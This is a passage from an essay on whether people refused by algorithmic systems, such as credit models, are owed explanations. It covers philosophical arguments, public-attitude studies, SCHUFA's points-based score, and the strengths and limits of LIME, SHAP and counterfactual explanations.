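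The case of Kyle Behm, which Vredenburgh discusses, helps explain why evidence of a mistake would not be enough. Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that information.

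Kyle managed without an explanation, but his father was a lawyer, and most applicants do not have that help. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to realise that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign of it. To object, she needs to know why the employer thought the score relevant. She could do even less with an accuracy figure, though it is also evidence of a sort.

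### Whether something else would do

Several critics think this argument proves too little. *No right to an explanation*, a paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, rejects the most popular versions of a right to an explanation, including one that covers specific bureaucratic decisions, and concludes that in most cases no such right exists.

One ground for doubt is that an appeal might protect the same interest. The bank could let any refused applicant have a loan officer assess her afresh, without telling her what led the model to reject her. Examination boards similarly let a second examiner mark a script, and the candidate need not know what the first examiner disliked. But the script already contains everything the second examiner needs, while a loan applicant may have to produce further documents and won't know which ones would help. A fresh assessment also doesn't help someone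 prepare for next year's application.

Compensation works even less well here, because it requires identifying the people the bank wronged, and the bank does not know which 600 of its 1,200 refused applicants would have repaid. It could pay all 1,200 a small sum, but that would be a fee for refusing people, and those with a good case would still have no loan.

Another objection is that people can game the reasons they are given. For example, the lender in Asia used a model that marked down applicants who had a personal loan but no credit card. If the lender published this, applicants could take out a card they did not need without becoming more likely to repay. Once enough of them did so, the pattern would no longer predict repayment.

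Vredenburgh's response is to tell people about the causes of a good outcome rather than the proxies for it. A ranking that measures student welfare by sports facilities encourages universities to build gyms, whereas telling universities what helps students gives them a reason to provide it. But if an applicant follows such advice and pays down her debts, the model may still mark her down for having no credit card. Explaining the causes helps her only if the model rewards them, so the bank may have to change its model as well as its letters to meet the gaming objection.

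An explanation can be useful even when the person cannot change the reason for the decision. Suppose a bank rejects a man's application because of a bankruptcy four years ago. He cannot undo the bankruptcy, but he can check that the record is really his, and he learns not to waste time on another application this month. An explanation is less useful to a family that lost a lottery for a nursery place. They can ask whether the draw was honest, but there is no reason to learn for why they in particular lost.

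Vredenburgh thinks the drawbacks of her proposal are acceptable, partly because legal systems already require reasons in several areas. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) identify a drawback she may have underestimated. They argue that an explanation can support self-advocacy only if it tracks the truth and can be independently checked. These two requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. An editor choosing first novels, for example, may choose better by trained judgement than by criteria she could state and an outsider could verify. If her employer let her use only such criteria, the books she chose would probably be worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to such explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases.

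Lending is less open-ended than publishing, because a bank knows in advance that success means the borrower repays. But the bank still has to discover which facts predict repayment. So the objection may have some force against the bank's critics, but how much depends on the accuracy the bank would lose by deciding on grounds it can state.

### Power that people can check

Vredenburgh starts from what individuals need, while Seth Lazar, another philosopher, starts from the power that others have over them. MINT Lab's *New Draft* gives Lazar's thesis in his own words. He argues that institutions are using inscrutable computer systems to create new power over people and to intensify existing power. Such power is generally permissible only if its holders have the proper authority and exercise it by legitimate procedures. Both conditions depend on publicity, which means that reasonably competent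 members of the community must be able to determine that they are met.

No accuracy figure could satisfy this requirement. A police chief who locks people up without charge or trial is abusing his office even if 99% of them really are dangerous criminals. Being right about whom to detain does not give him the authority to detain them or make his procedure fair.

Lazar's argument does not obviously entitle the refused woman to a letter about her own file, since the requirement concerns what the community can find out. Regulators, courts and journalists could do much of the checking. Much of what they need to know is about people's choices rather than the model. In Durham, senior officers decided that missing a future serious offender was worse than a false alarm, and the public can argue about that choice without tracing anyone's case through 509 decision trees. Similarly, someone at the bank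 chose 0.3 as the threshold for refusing applicants. But if a model might be turning people down on grounds the law forbids, knowing who approved it is not enough, and someone outside the institution has to be able to find out what it relies on.

One could reject the publicity requirement. Perhaps a court that scrupulously follows fair procedures behind closed doors is legitimate even though citizens cannot tell. Lazar's supporters can answer that citizens could not distinguish this court from a corrupt one. That is a serious defect, but it is less clear that it makes the honest court illegitimate.

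The argument is also weaker when the decision-maker has less power. One bank among twenty has little power over the woman, but a company that sells its scores to all twenty has a lot, and so does the state.

### Being treated as an individual

The refused woman has never defaulted on anything. The bank turned her down because other people with similar files defaulted, and she may feel that it has not considered her at all. Philosophers describe this complaint as a claim to be treated as an individual, but they have found it hard to say what that involves.

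Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), suggests that treating someone as an individual means taking account of all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available. This doesn't rule out statistics. A model with 200 inputs might treat the woman more as an individual than a loan officer who glances at her salary and address. Developers who make a model more accurate by giving it more relevant information about each applicant also go some way towards meeting the claim to be treated as an individual.

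In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Benjamin Eidelson argues that whoever judges the woman must respect her autonomy. They must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has shaped her life by her choices, and must not belittle her capacity to choose for herself. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, but one relies mainly on how the woman's neighbours repaid their loans and the other on how she repaid hers. Eidelson could object to the first and accept the second. To know which kind of model she faces, the woman needs at least a list of the main inputs, which is already a modest causal explanation.

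The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought that the complaint relied on a false contrast. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he discussed the American rule that airline pilots had to retire at 60. Testing each pilot's health and reflexes would seem fairer to one who is fit at 61, but a test is also a generalisation, because it assumes that this pilot will fly the way people with such results usually do. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who reads a payslip is generalising from earlier borrowers with similar incomes. The woman could object that the bank used a crude generalisation when a better one was available, but not that it generalised.

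Schauer is right that nobody can judge an unknown future without generalising, but that doesn't make every accurate generalisation fair to use. A missed payment is something the woman did herself, whereas she had no control over her neighbours' payments. Which of these facts may count against her is a question about justifying reasons, and the bank could not settle it by measuring which one better predicts default.

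### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, the computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) try to turn the complaint into something a court could apply. Every rule that an algorithm derives from data has exceptions, people whom it does not fit. Nobody can list them in advance, because a developer who could would correct the rule. High accuracy means that the rule works well on average, but it may still not work for a particular applicant. Cen and Raghavan therefore want to reverse the presumption that an accurate rule fits the person it is applied to. Before harming someone because of such a rule, a decision-maker should take care to rule out that she is an exception, and should take more care the worse the harm.

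They propose to assess this by three factors. The first is individualisation, or how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Adding information usually helps, but it can leave too few comparable people. Suppose the bank estimates the woman's risk from 500 past borrowers in her age and income bracket. If it also matches them to her on five yes-or-no facts that each halve the group, only about 16 remain. One default more or fewer then moves her estimated risk by six percentage points.

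The second factor is uncertainty. More information can reduce some of it, but not the part that depends on the future, such as whether the woman will lose her job. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at a baby's birth whether to confine it for life because it might one day commit murder. Even if the officials used every fact available at birth, they would be far too uncertain about any baby's future to justify confining it.

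The third factor, harm, determines how much individualisation and certainty to demand. A cursory look may be enough when little is at stake. At the other extreme, the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) because a penalty that grave and irrevocable requires attention to the individual offender.

A decision-maker can violate this right even when the decision is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes impose the correct sentence, but would still have wronged those defendants. A lender who takes proper care can respect the right and still be wrong about an applicant. Because the right doesn't depend on whether the decision was correct, it can be applied in lending, where nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

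Lenders would have to justify a rule on all three counts before using it. If an applicant complained afterwards, Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. She would first show that the lender had neglected one of the factors. The lender could answer that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed others disproportionately. She could then propose an alternative that avoids these problems.

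The woman's calibrated score of 0.42 means that 58% of applicants with that score would repay. If she loses a home because of the refusal, the bank has done her serious harm on rather weak grounds. The bank might have to investigate every application between 0.3 and 0.5 further, or lend to more of those applicants and accept the losses. But Cen and Raghavan also advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when uncertainty is too high, and it is not always obvious which option that is. A loan she can't repay could leave her worse off than a refusal. When a hospital has one liver and two patients, avoiding harm to one means denying the other a transplant.

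The right also does not guarantee that she will be given reasons. A bank could largely respect it by reporting better statistics, such as how well its scores work for people with short credit histories and how wide the margin of error around 0.42 is. Cen and Raghavan's argument is a strong objection to answering her with the 90% figure, but more specific figures might satisfy them.

### What people say they want

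Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) also asked members of the public what they think of such decisions, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Their three studies, run in the laboratory and online, used fictional cases in which a computer decided against someone by refusing a loan or a promotion, setting a car insurance premium, moving a passenger off an overbooked flight, or freezing a bank account. Participants saw explanations in four styles, which described how much each input had counted, what change would have altered the result, which past case was most similar, or how the outcomes were distributed across groups such as age bands.

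The remark in the title is close to the claim to be treated as an individual. Participants' other concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When participants saw only one, differences between the situations hid any effect of the explanations. A real applicant gets one letter, with no others to compare it to, so a bank that showed people four drafts and asked which was fairest might learn little about how customers would react to the one they chose.

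Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) instead varied how much information participants received about automated loan decisions. The amount affected whether participants felt properly informed, and those who did tended to find the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for recommendations they could act on, as one would expect from Vredenburgh's argument about planning. People may also want a justification. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people who face a decision ask about more than how the system produced it, because they see the system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution behind it.

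None of this shows how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues put that question to two English citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Rueda and colleagues reported these same juries' preference for accuracy in kidney matching. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who met for five days and chose between three systems. The more accurate systems explained less. Jurors favoured accuracy in stroke diagnosis too, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others notice bias in the system. Thirty-six people is a small sample, but they had much longer to think than survey respondents do.

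Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues used a larger sample, 2,475 people across seven studies, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants thought it more important that a system be interpretable when the stakes were high and resources scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. Apparently, many people would like an explanation but would not accept many more wrong decisions to get one.

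This is hard to reconcile fully with the juries' votes on recruitment and criminal justice. Five days of discussion may have changed the jurors' minds, or they may have cared more about explanation in those two settings. Either way, people who choose a policy in advance do not know whether it will count against them. If most would trade reasons for accuracy, that is relevant to which model a public body should buy, but it does not show that a refused applicant has no claim to a reason.

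When people want a human to decide their case, part of what they want may be accuracy. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, seemingly more because they believed a human would be accurate and thorough than because a human would give them a chance to be heard. Evidence that the AI judge was more accurate might therefore persuade some people who objected to it.

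### Explanations that calm people

In 2026, researchers in Dublin reported a study of how explanations affect people's reactions to losing in court. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group was told how the AI worked, a second was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

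| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Respect was the strongest link between explanation and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. This gives some support to the idea that reasons matter to people apart from any practical use.

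The fall in the wish to appeal is more worrying. The ruling was imaginary, so participants could not check whether the explanation was true, and receiving one did not make the ruling more likely to be correct. The two kinds of explanation also had almost the same effect on the wish to appeal, differing by only 0.13 points. A court could give every litigant the same leaflet about how its AI works in general. The leaflet would not help them judge whether the court had got their own case wrong, yet it might discourage them from appealing nearly as much as an explanation of their case would.

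An older experiment shows that even an empty reason can persuade people. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the requester claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the requester gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the bare request or the empty reason, and 42% agreed if the requester claimed to be in a rush.

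So people may be harder to placate when they have something to lose, as nobody does in an imaginary court case. It is not known whether real litigants would react like the Dublin participants. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in UK justice, found no study of the effects on people when an AI-assisted process triaged, advised on or decided their own legal matter.

A fall in appeals is good if the people who no longer appeal had weak cases. Suppose that 40% of the bank's 1,200 refused applicants appeal when they get no reason, and that the bank could send one of two letters instead. The first is soothing and discourages everyone equally from appealing. The second accurately lists what counted against each applicant, so those with a good case recognise it and most of the others see that they have none.

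| | Appeals by the 600 who would have repaid | Appeals by the 600 who would have defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Soothing letter | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Informative letter | 300 | 90 | 390 |

Both letters reduce the number of appeals, and a bank that looked only at the total would choose the soothing one. Compared with giving no reason, the soothing letter stops 60 people with a good case from appealing, while the informative letter prompts 60 more of them to appeal. A survey of trust might not reveal this difference. To detect it, researchers would have to include some decisions they know to be wrong and test whether the explanation makes people more likely to challenge those in particular.

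Binns and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They studied how fair people found a decision, not whether the explanation was faithful to the model, and acknowledged that explanations could become "just comforting stories". They added that an explanation style that makes decisions seem fairer by exploiting people's biases might be open to the same objection as paternalistic "nudges". Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, also sees a risk of domination and conformism, and discusses credit scoring as an example. A borrower who learns what the model rewards may change how she lives to meet those criteria without ever asking whether the bank should use them.

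Vredenburgh's argument does not support explanations that merely calm people. A borrower who believes a soothing but false letter may drop an appeal she would have won, or spend a year improving something that never counted against her.

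## Two ways to supply reasons: readable models and explanations computed afterwards

A refusal letter helps the woman only if it correctly explains the model's decision. The bank can ensure this by using a readable model, one simple enough for the whole calculation to fit in the letter. Or it can keep an opaque model and run separate software afterwards to find out what led to the refusal.

### Rudin's case against opaque models

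Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She thinks nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. When she wrote the paper, she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

Explanation software often builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that a perfect imitation would be the original model in readable form, so the bank could use it to make decisions and discard the opaque model. If the bank still needs the opaque model, the imitation must get some applicants wrong, as Vredenburgh's simpler set of rules would, and nobody who sees only the explanations can tell which applicants.

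An imitation can also match a model's results while using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of racial bias. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a formula that includes race could match the scores well even if COMPAS never uses race. If a defendant were told "your score is high because you are black", that explanation might therefore be false.

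Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. The tool needs more than 130 entries about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with 11% for a form with twelve entries. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and a judge who cannot see inside the tool may not realise they need to.

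The argument about perfect imitation is persuasive against software that claims to reproduce the whole model, but much weaker against partial statements. "If your debts had been £1,000 lower, the model would have approved you" can be exactly true of an opaque model while revealing almost nothing else about it.

Rudin answers that an explanation can leave out so much that it is useless. She shows two heat maps of the areas a neural network relied on in a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. That is a good objection to heat maps, but how much an explanation may omit depends on what it is used for. To decide whether the bank can keep its opaque model, one has to look at particular methods of explanation.

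### How much accuracy a readable model costs

None of this would persuade a bank if readable models made many more mistakes. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or missed payments. One of her exhibits is a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

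1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but the algorithm chose it by making this sum as small as possible:

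share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule stays in the list only if it removes errors on at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is very hard in general, but on these data it took less than a minute. The list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy rather than scale. Neither method is very accurate, either. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward County data, while a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Showing that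 complexity does not improve accuracy requires comparing readable models with the best opaque ones. Rudin cites such comparisons for many types of crime, in which the standard learning methods did about as well as the readable models.

Her work on New York City's electricity grid suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. On a fixed set of data about cables and manholes, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more when they read the results, found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and started again. The most accurate models that resulted were short.

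More recent evidence mostly supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, a 2025 paper by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular data sets, over 68,500 training runs. It found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. An additive model draws one curve for each input and adds up the results, so a person can see from the income curve what each level of income contributes. But forty curves are much harder to follow than four rules, and a refused applicant might not call such a model readable.

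Opaque models are improving too. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, beat the previous methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. So developers have to measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models again for each problem and each generation of models.

Rudin proposes two rules that would force the comparison. The stricter one forbids an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one requires anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder rule seems hard to object to, since without that figure the bank cannot say what it gained by giving up readability. The question apparently seldom comes up, because, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most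 people who use machine learning do not try to build a readable model.

### A points table with 68 million people in it

SCHUFA, a private German company, is now trying out a readable credit score on a national scale. It holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, shops and phone companies ask it whether a customer is likely to pay. Its new score, introduced on 17 March 2026, adds up points for twelve published criteria. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives about 250 data attributes for the old method, but Hallo Wochenende, citing SCHUFA, gives 100 criteria. BIIA describes the twelve as a selection from 250 possible criteria, so the larger figure may count what SCHUFA could have used, not what it did use.

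Suppose the refused woman lives in Germany. She recently paid off an overdue phone bill that the phone company had reported, moved house three months ago, and has never taken out a loan. The ranges in this table come from Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026).

| Criterion | Possible points | Her file | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | One, just settled | 100 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Over 20 years | 69 |
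| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Over 15 years | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
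| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 676 |

Expatica lists scores of 776 points and above as outstanding, 709 to 775 as good, and 642 to 708 as acceptable. Her 676 points are acceptable, but the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* reports that about 62% of people are in the top class and another 20% in the next.

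The table shows her that the settled default lowers her score by 164 points, so if the bill was never hers, she knows how much a correction would add. If she had stayed in a flat where she had lived for ten years, she would have 63 more points and a total of 739, which is good. She can also use the table to plan. In a year, under SCHUFA's rules, the settled default will bring her 135 points instead of 100, and her address will bring at least six. If nothing else changes, she will then have at least 717 points. This is close to what Vredenburgh wanted for people who have to deal with powerful institutions.

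Outsiders can also check some of SCHUFA's claims. SCHUFA reports that it has cut the weight of enquiries to around 20%, from 40% in its previous score for banks. The two rows on enquiries add up to 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6%, so the new figure is about right. The published points can't be used to check the 40% figure.

But she cannot read a probability of default off her 676 points. SCHUFA dropped percentages for the sake of clarity. Rudin prints a points table for reoffending that keeps them. A total of 1 point means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, 2 points mean 73.1%, and 3 points mean 88.1%. Anyone with the right records could test the table's calibration by comparing those percentages with actual arrest rates. The woman can check SCHUFA's addition, but she has to rely on SCHUFA for the claim that people like her are a slightly higher risk.

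### A rule that people can read and still object to

SCHUFA awards no points to people who have lived at their address for less than seven months and 94 to those who have been there for 20 years. It justifies this by saying that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who moved recently. That may well be true, but like the bank's 90%, it is a fact about a group that the woman belongs to.

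Many people do not accept it. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from March to May 2026. One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another, with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, had received 695 points. Others had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank account or phone contract, and some now felt pressure to stay with a provider to protect their score. The federation picked out striking cases, so the collection can't show how common such complaints are.

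One could see the complaints as a success, because a customer who objects to the points for an old credit card has understood the rule and is arguing about whether it is fair. Nobody can do that with a model of 4.2 million decision points. Several people, however, told the advice centres that they still did not know why their score had fallen, and that SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general information. One wanted to correct the date he had moved in, and SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate.

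There is also some doubt about whether companies base their decisions on the readable score. When SCHUFA introduced it, the company said that individuals and companies would see the same score for the first time. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's partner companies were to use it at first, with half expected by the end of the year, and that banks would not apply it before 2028. On 30 September 2026, Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) summarised an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The journalists found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published one, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the charge that it lacks transparency, although companies can get additional credit data from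 it on request.

A published points table explains a lender's decision only if the lender used that table to make it. If the lender used one of the other scores, the woman's 676 points do not explain her refusal, even if she added them up correctly.

### Where points tables run out

A points table needs inputs that mean something on their own. A scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and a pixel that shows a tumour in one scan can show healthy tissue in the next, so it makes no sense to assign fixed points to a dark pixel at a given position. Text has the same problem, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

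Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. One approach is to make a network compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples, so that a radiologist can see which earlier cases led to the result. This helps, but the radiologist still can't follow how the network calculates that two patches of tissue are alike. Such a network falls somewhere between an opaque model and a short table in readability. Developers who want to give reasons for an image model's output usually end up explaining it afterwards.

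### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Three methods are widely used, and a very small credit model can show how they differ. The model refuses applicants who have both a low income and a short time in their job, and it approves everyone else. The woman meets both conditions, so it refuses her. The model's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works as follows:

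1. Make many altered copies of the woman's file.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more it resembles her real file.
4. Fit a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.
5. Present the coefficients in that formula as the explanation.

The small model can receive only four different files. If all four count equally, the formula that fits best is 0.5 for low income, plus 0.5 for short tenure, minus 0.25. For the woman, the formula gives 0.75, but the model's actual output is 1.

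Now suppose the software halves a copy's weight for each factor that differs from the woman's file. Both coefficients rise to 0.67. If it makes distant copies count for almost nothing, both come close to 1. The model and her file stay the same throughout. Only a setting in the explanation software changes, and that setting has no obviously correct value. With dozens of inputs, the software also samples the copies at random, so two runs on the same refusal can produce different explanations.

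### Dividing up the refusal

Several of the finance professionals in Evite and colleagues' study used SHAP, a method Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in a 2017 paper. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. SHAP divides the difference between the woman's result and a baseline among the inputs in the same way.

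The calculation starts with a baseline applicant who has neither problem and whom the model approves. It replaces the baseline values with the woman's own one at a time, measuring how much the output changes at each step, and repeats this in every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes across those orders.

| Order | Change from low income | Change from short tenure |
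|---|---|---|
| Income first, then tenure | 0 | 1 |
| Tenure first, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

The model refuses only people with both problems, so low income changes nothing if it is added first and turns an approval into a refusal if it is added second. The other problem works the same way, so each receives half. A large part of the method's appeal is that the shares add up to the whole refusal and inputs with the same effect get the same share.

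But the woman is likely to misread "half income, half tenure" as meaning that a higher income would solve only half her problem, when changing either factor alone would get her the loan.

Suppose a second bank refuses anyone who has a low income *or* a short tenure. Whichever factor comes first makes the whole difference and the other adds nothing, so the averages are again one half each. But this bank would still refuse her if she changed only one factor. Both banks could truthfully send her the same SHAP explanation, and she could not tell from it whether she has to change one factor or both.

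The values also depend on the baseline. If the first bank compares her with its typical applicant, and that applicant has a low income, then income makes no difference in either order, so short tenure gets a value of 1 and income gets 0.

Going through every order is also impractical, because *n* inputs have *n*! orders, which is about 3 × 10³⁸ for the 34 inputs of Durham's HART model. The software therefore has to estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

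### Finding the smallest change that would help

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the refusal. It states which change in the input would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). To find one, software searches for an altered file *x′* that makes this sum small:

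λ × (*f*(*x′*) − desired score)² + distance between *x* and *x′*

Here *x* is the woman's real file and *f* is the model. The first part pushes the score towards the result she wants, and λ sets the weight of that part. The second part keeps the altered file close to her own. Under the small model, she would have got the loan with a higher income, or with a longer time in her job. Wachter and her co-authors think it is often more informative to give people several such statements than to look for the single closest one.

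The method has an advantage over LIME and SHAP, because anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the changed file through it once and seeing whether the model approves it. Studies cited in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also suggest that people often prefer explanations that show how they could get a better outcome. The EU's highest court has remarked that a statement of this kind may be a sufficient explanation.

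A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, 2019) lists what has to hold for it to be useful. One assumption is that a change in the file corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a man with a low income and many years in his job applies to the second bank, which refuses people for either problem. The bank truthfully tells him that he would have got the loan with a higher income. He finds a better-paid job and applies again, and the bank refuses him because he has only just started there.

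The search also needs a common scale for pounds and months to determine which change is smaller. Software often bases this scale on how widely each input varies among past applicants, which has little to do with how hard the change would be for this applicant. The software also doesn't account for circumstances outside the file, so paying off £1,000 of debt may count as a small change even if the applicant needs that money for rent.

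Three further assumptions concern the model. The first is that it stays the same while she follows the advice, although banks retrain their models. The second is that further improvement never counts against an applicant, but a model might approve someone with £4,000 of debt and refuse someone with none, who has no record of repaying anything. The third is that the result is either yes or no, whereas many lenders would offer her a loan at a higher rate.

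Barocas and his co-authors also worry about the power this gives the bank. A real model may have hundreds of true counterfactuals for one refusal, and the bank has to pick the two or three that go into the letter. It could pick the ones that are easiest for the applicant or the ones that earn it the most money, and she would have no way to tell which it had done.

*Axiomatic Foundations* distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons. At the first bank, a higher income would be sufficient but not necessary, because a longer tenure would also work. At the second bank, a higher income is necessary for the woman but would not be enough on its own. According to the paper, nearly all existing programs produce one family of sufficient reasons for single cases. An applicant who uses them may therefore learn one way to get the loan but not which changes are necessary.

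### Whether the explanations are faithful

If LIME and SHAP both showed what a model really did, they should agree. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of them ran into disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. Two methods might name different inputs as the most important, rank them differently, or disagree about whether an input counted for or against a person. Practitioners tended to settle these conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. The sample is small, but the problem is not surprising, since LIME and SHAP measure slightly different things.

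One response is to train the opaque model differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanations as something developers can adjust during training, alongside accuracy. A bank might then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but agreement does not make explanations correct. In the small credit model, SHAP and the equal-weight version of LIME both give each factor one half, and both omit the fact that either change would be enough.

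A dishonest developer can also exploit how these methods work. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on altered files, many of which do not look like real people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can recognise such files. It can then use a forbidden factor, such as race, to decide on real applicants and a harmless factor to decide on the artificial files, so that the explanation lists only the harmless one. An auditor who relies on the explanation would clear the model. This trick does not work with Rudin's readable models, provided that the bank uses the model it publishes.

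Honest developers face a more basic difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result about methods with two properties. The contributions of the inputs must add up to the score's difference from the baseline, and the explanation of two models added together must be the sum of their separate explanations. SHAP has both properties. The theorem shows that, for any set of contributions and any way the score might respond to small changes in one input, such as income, a rich enough family of possible models includes one with those contributions and that response.

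The two banks are a simple case of the same problem, because their Shapley values are identical but the consequences for the woman differ. The theorem goes further, showing that someone who knows only these values can do no better than guess at random whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score.

The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but it doesn't show that they occur in the models banks use, and somebody who knows more about the model may be able to rule them out. As a remedy, the paper recommends deciding what you want to know and then running the model on the relevant changed files. If the woman wants to know whether £2,000 more income would help, the bank can change the income in her file and run the model again. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer tested counterfactuals to a chart of contributions when she wants to know what to do next.

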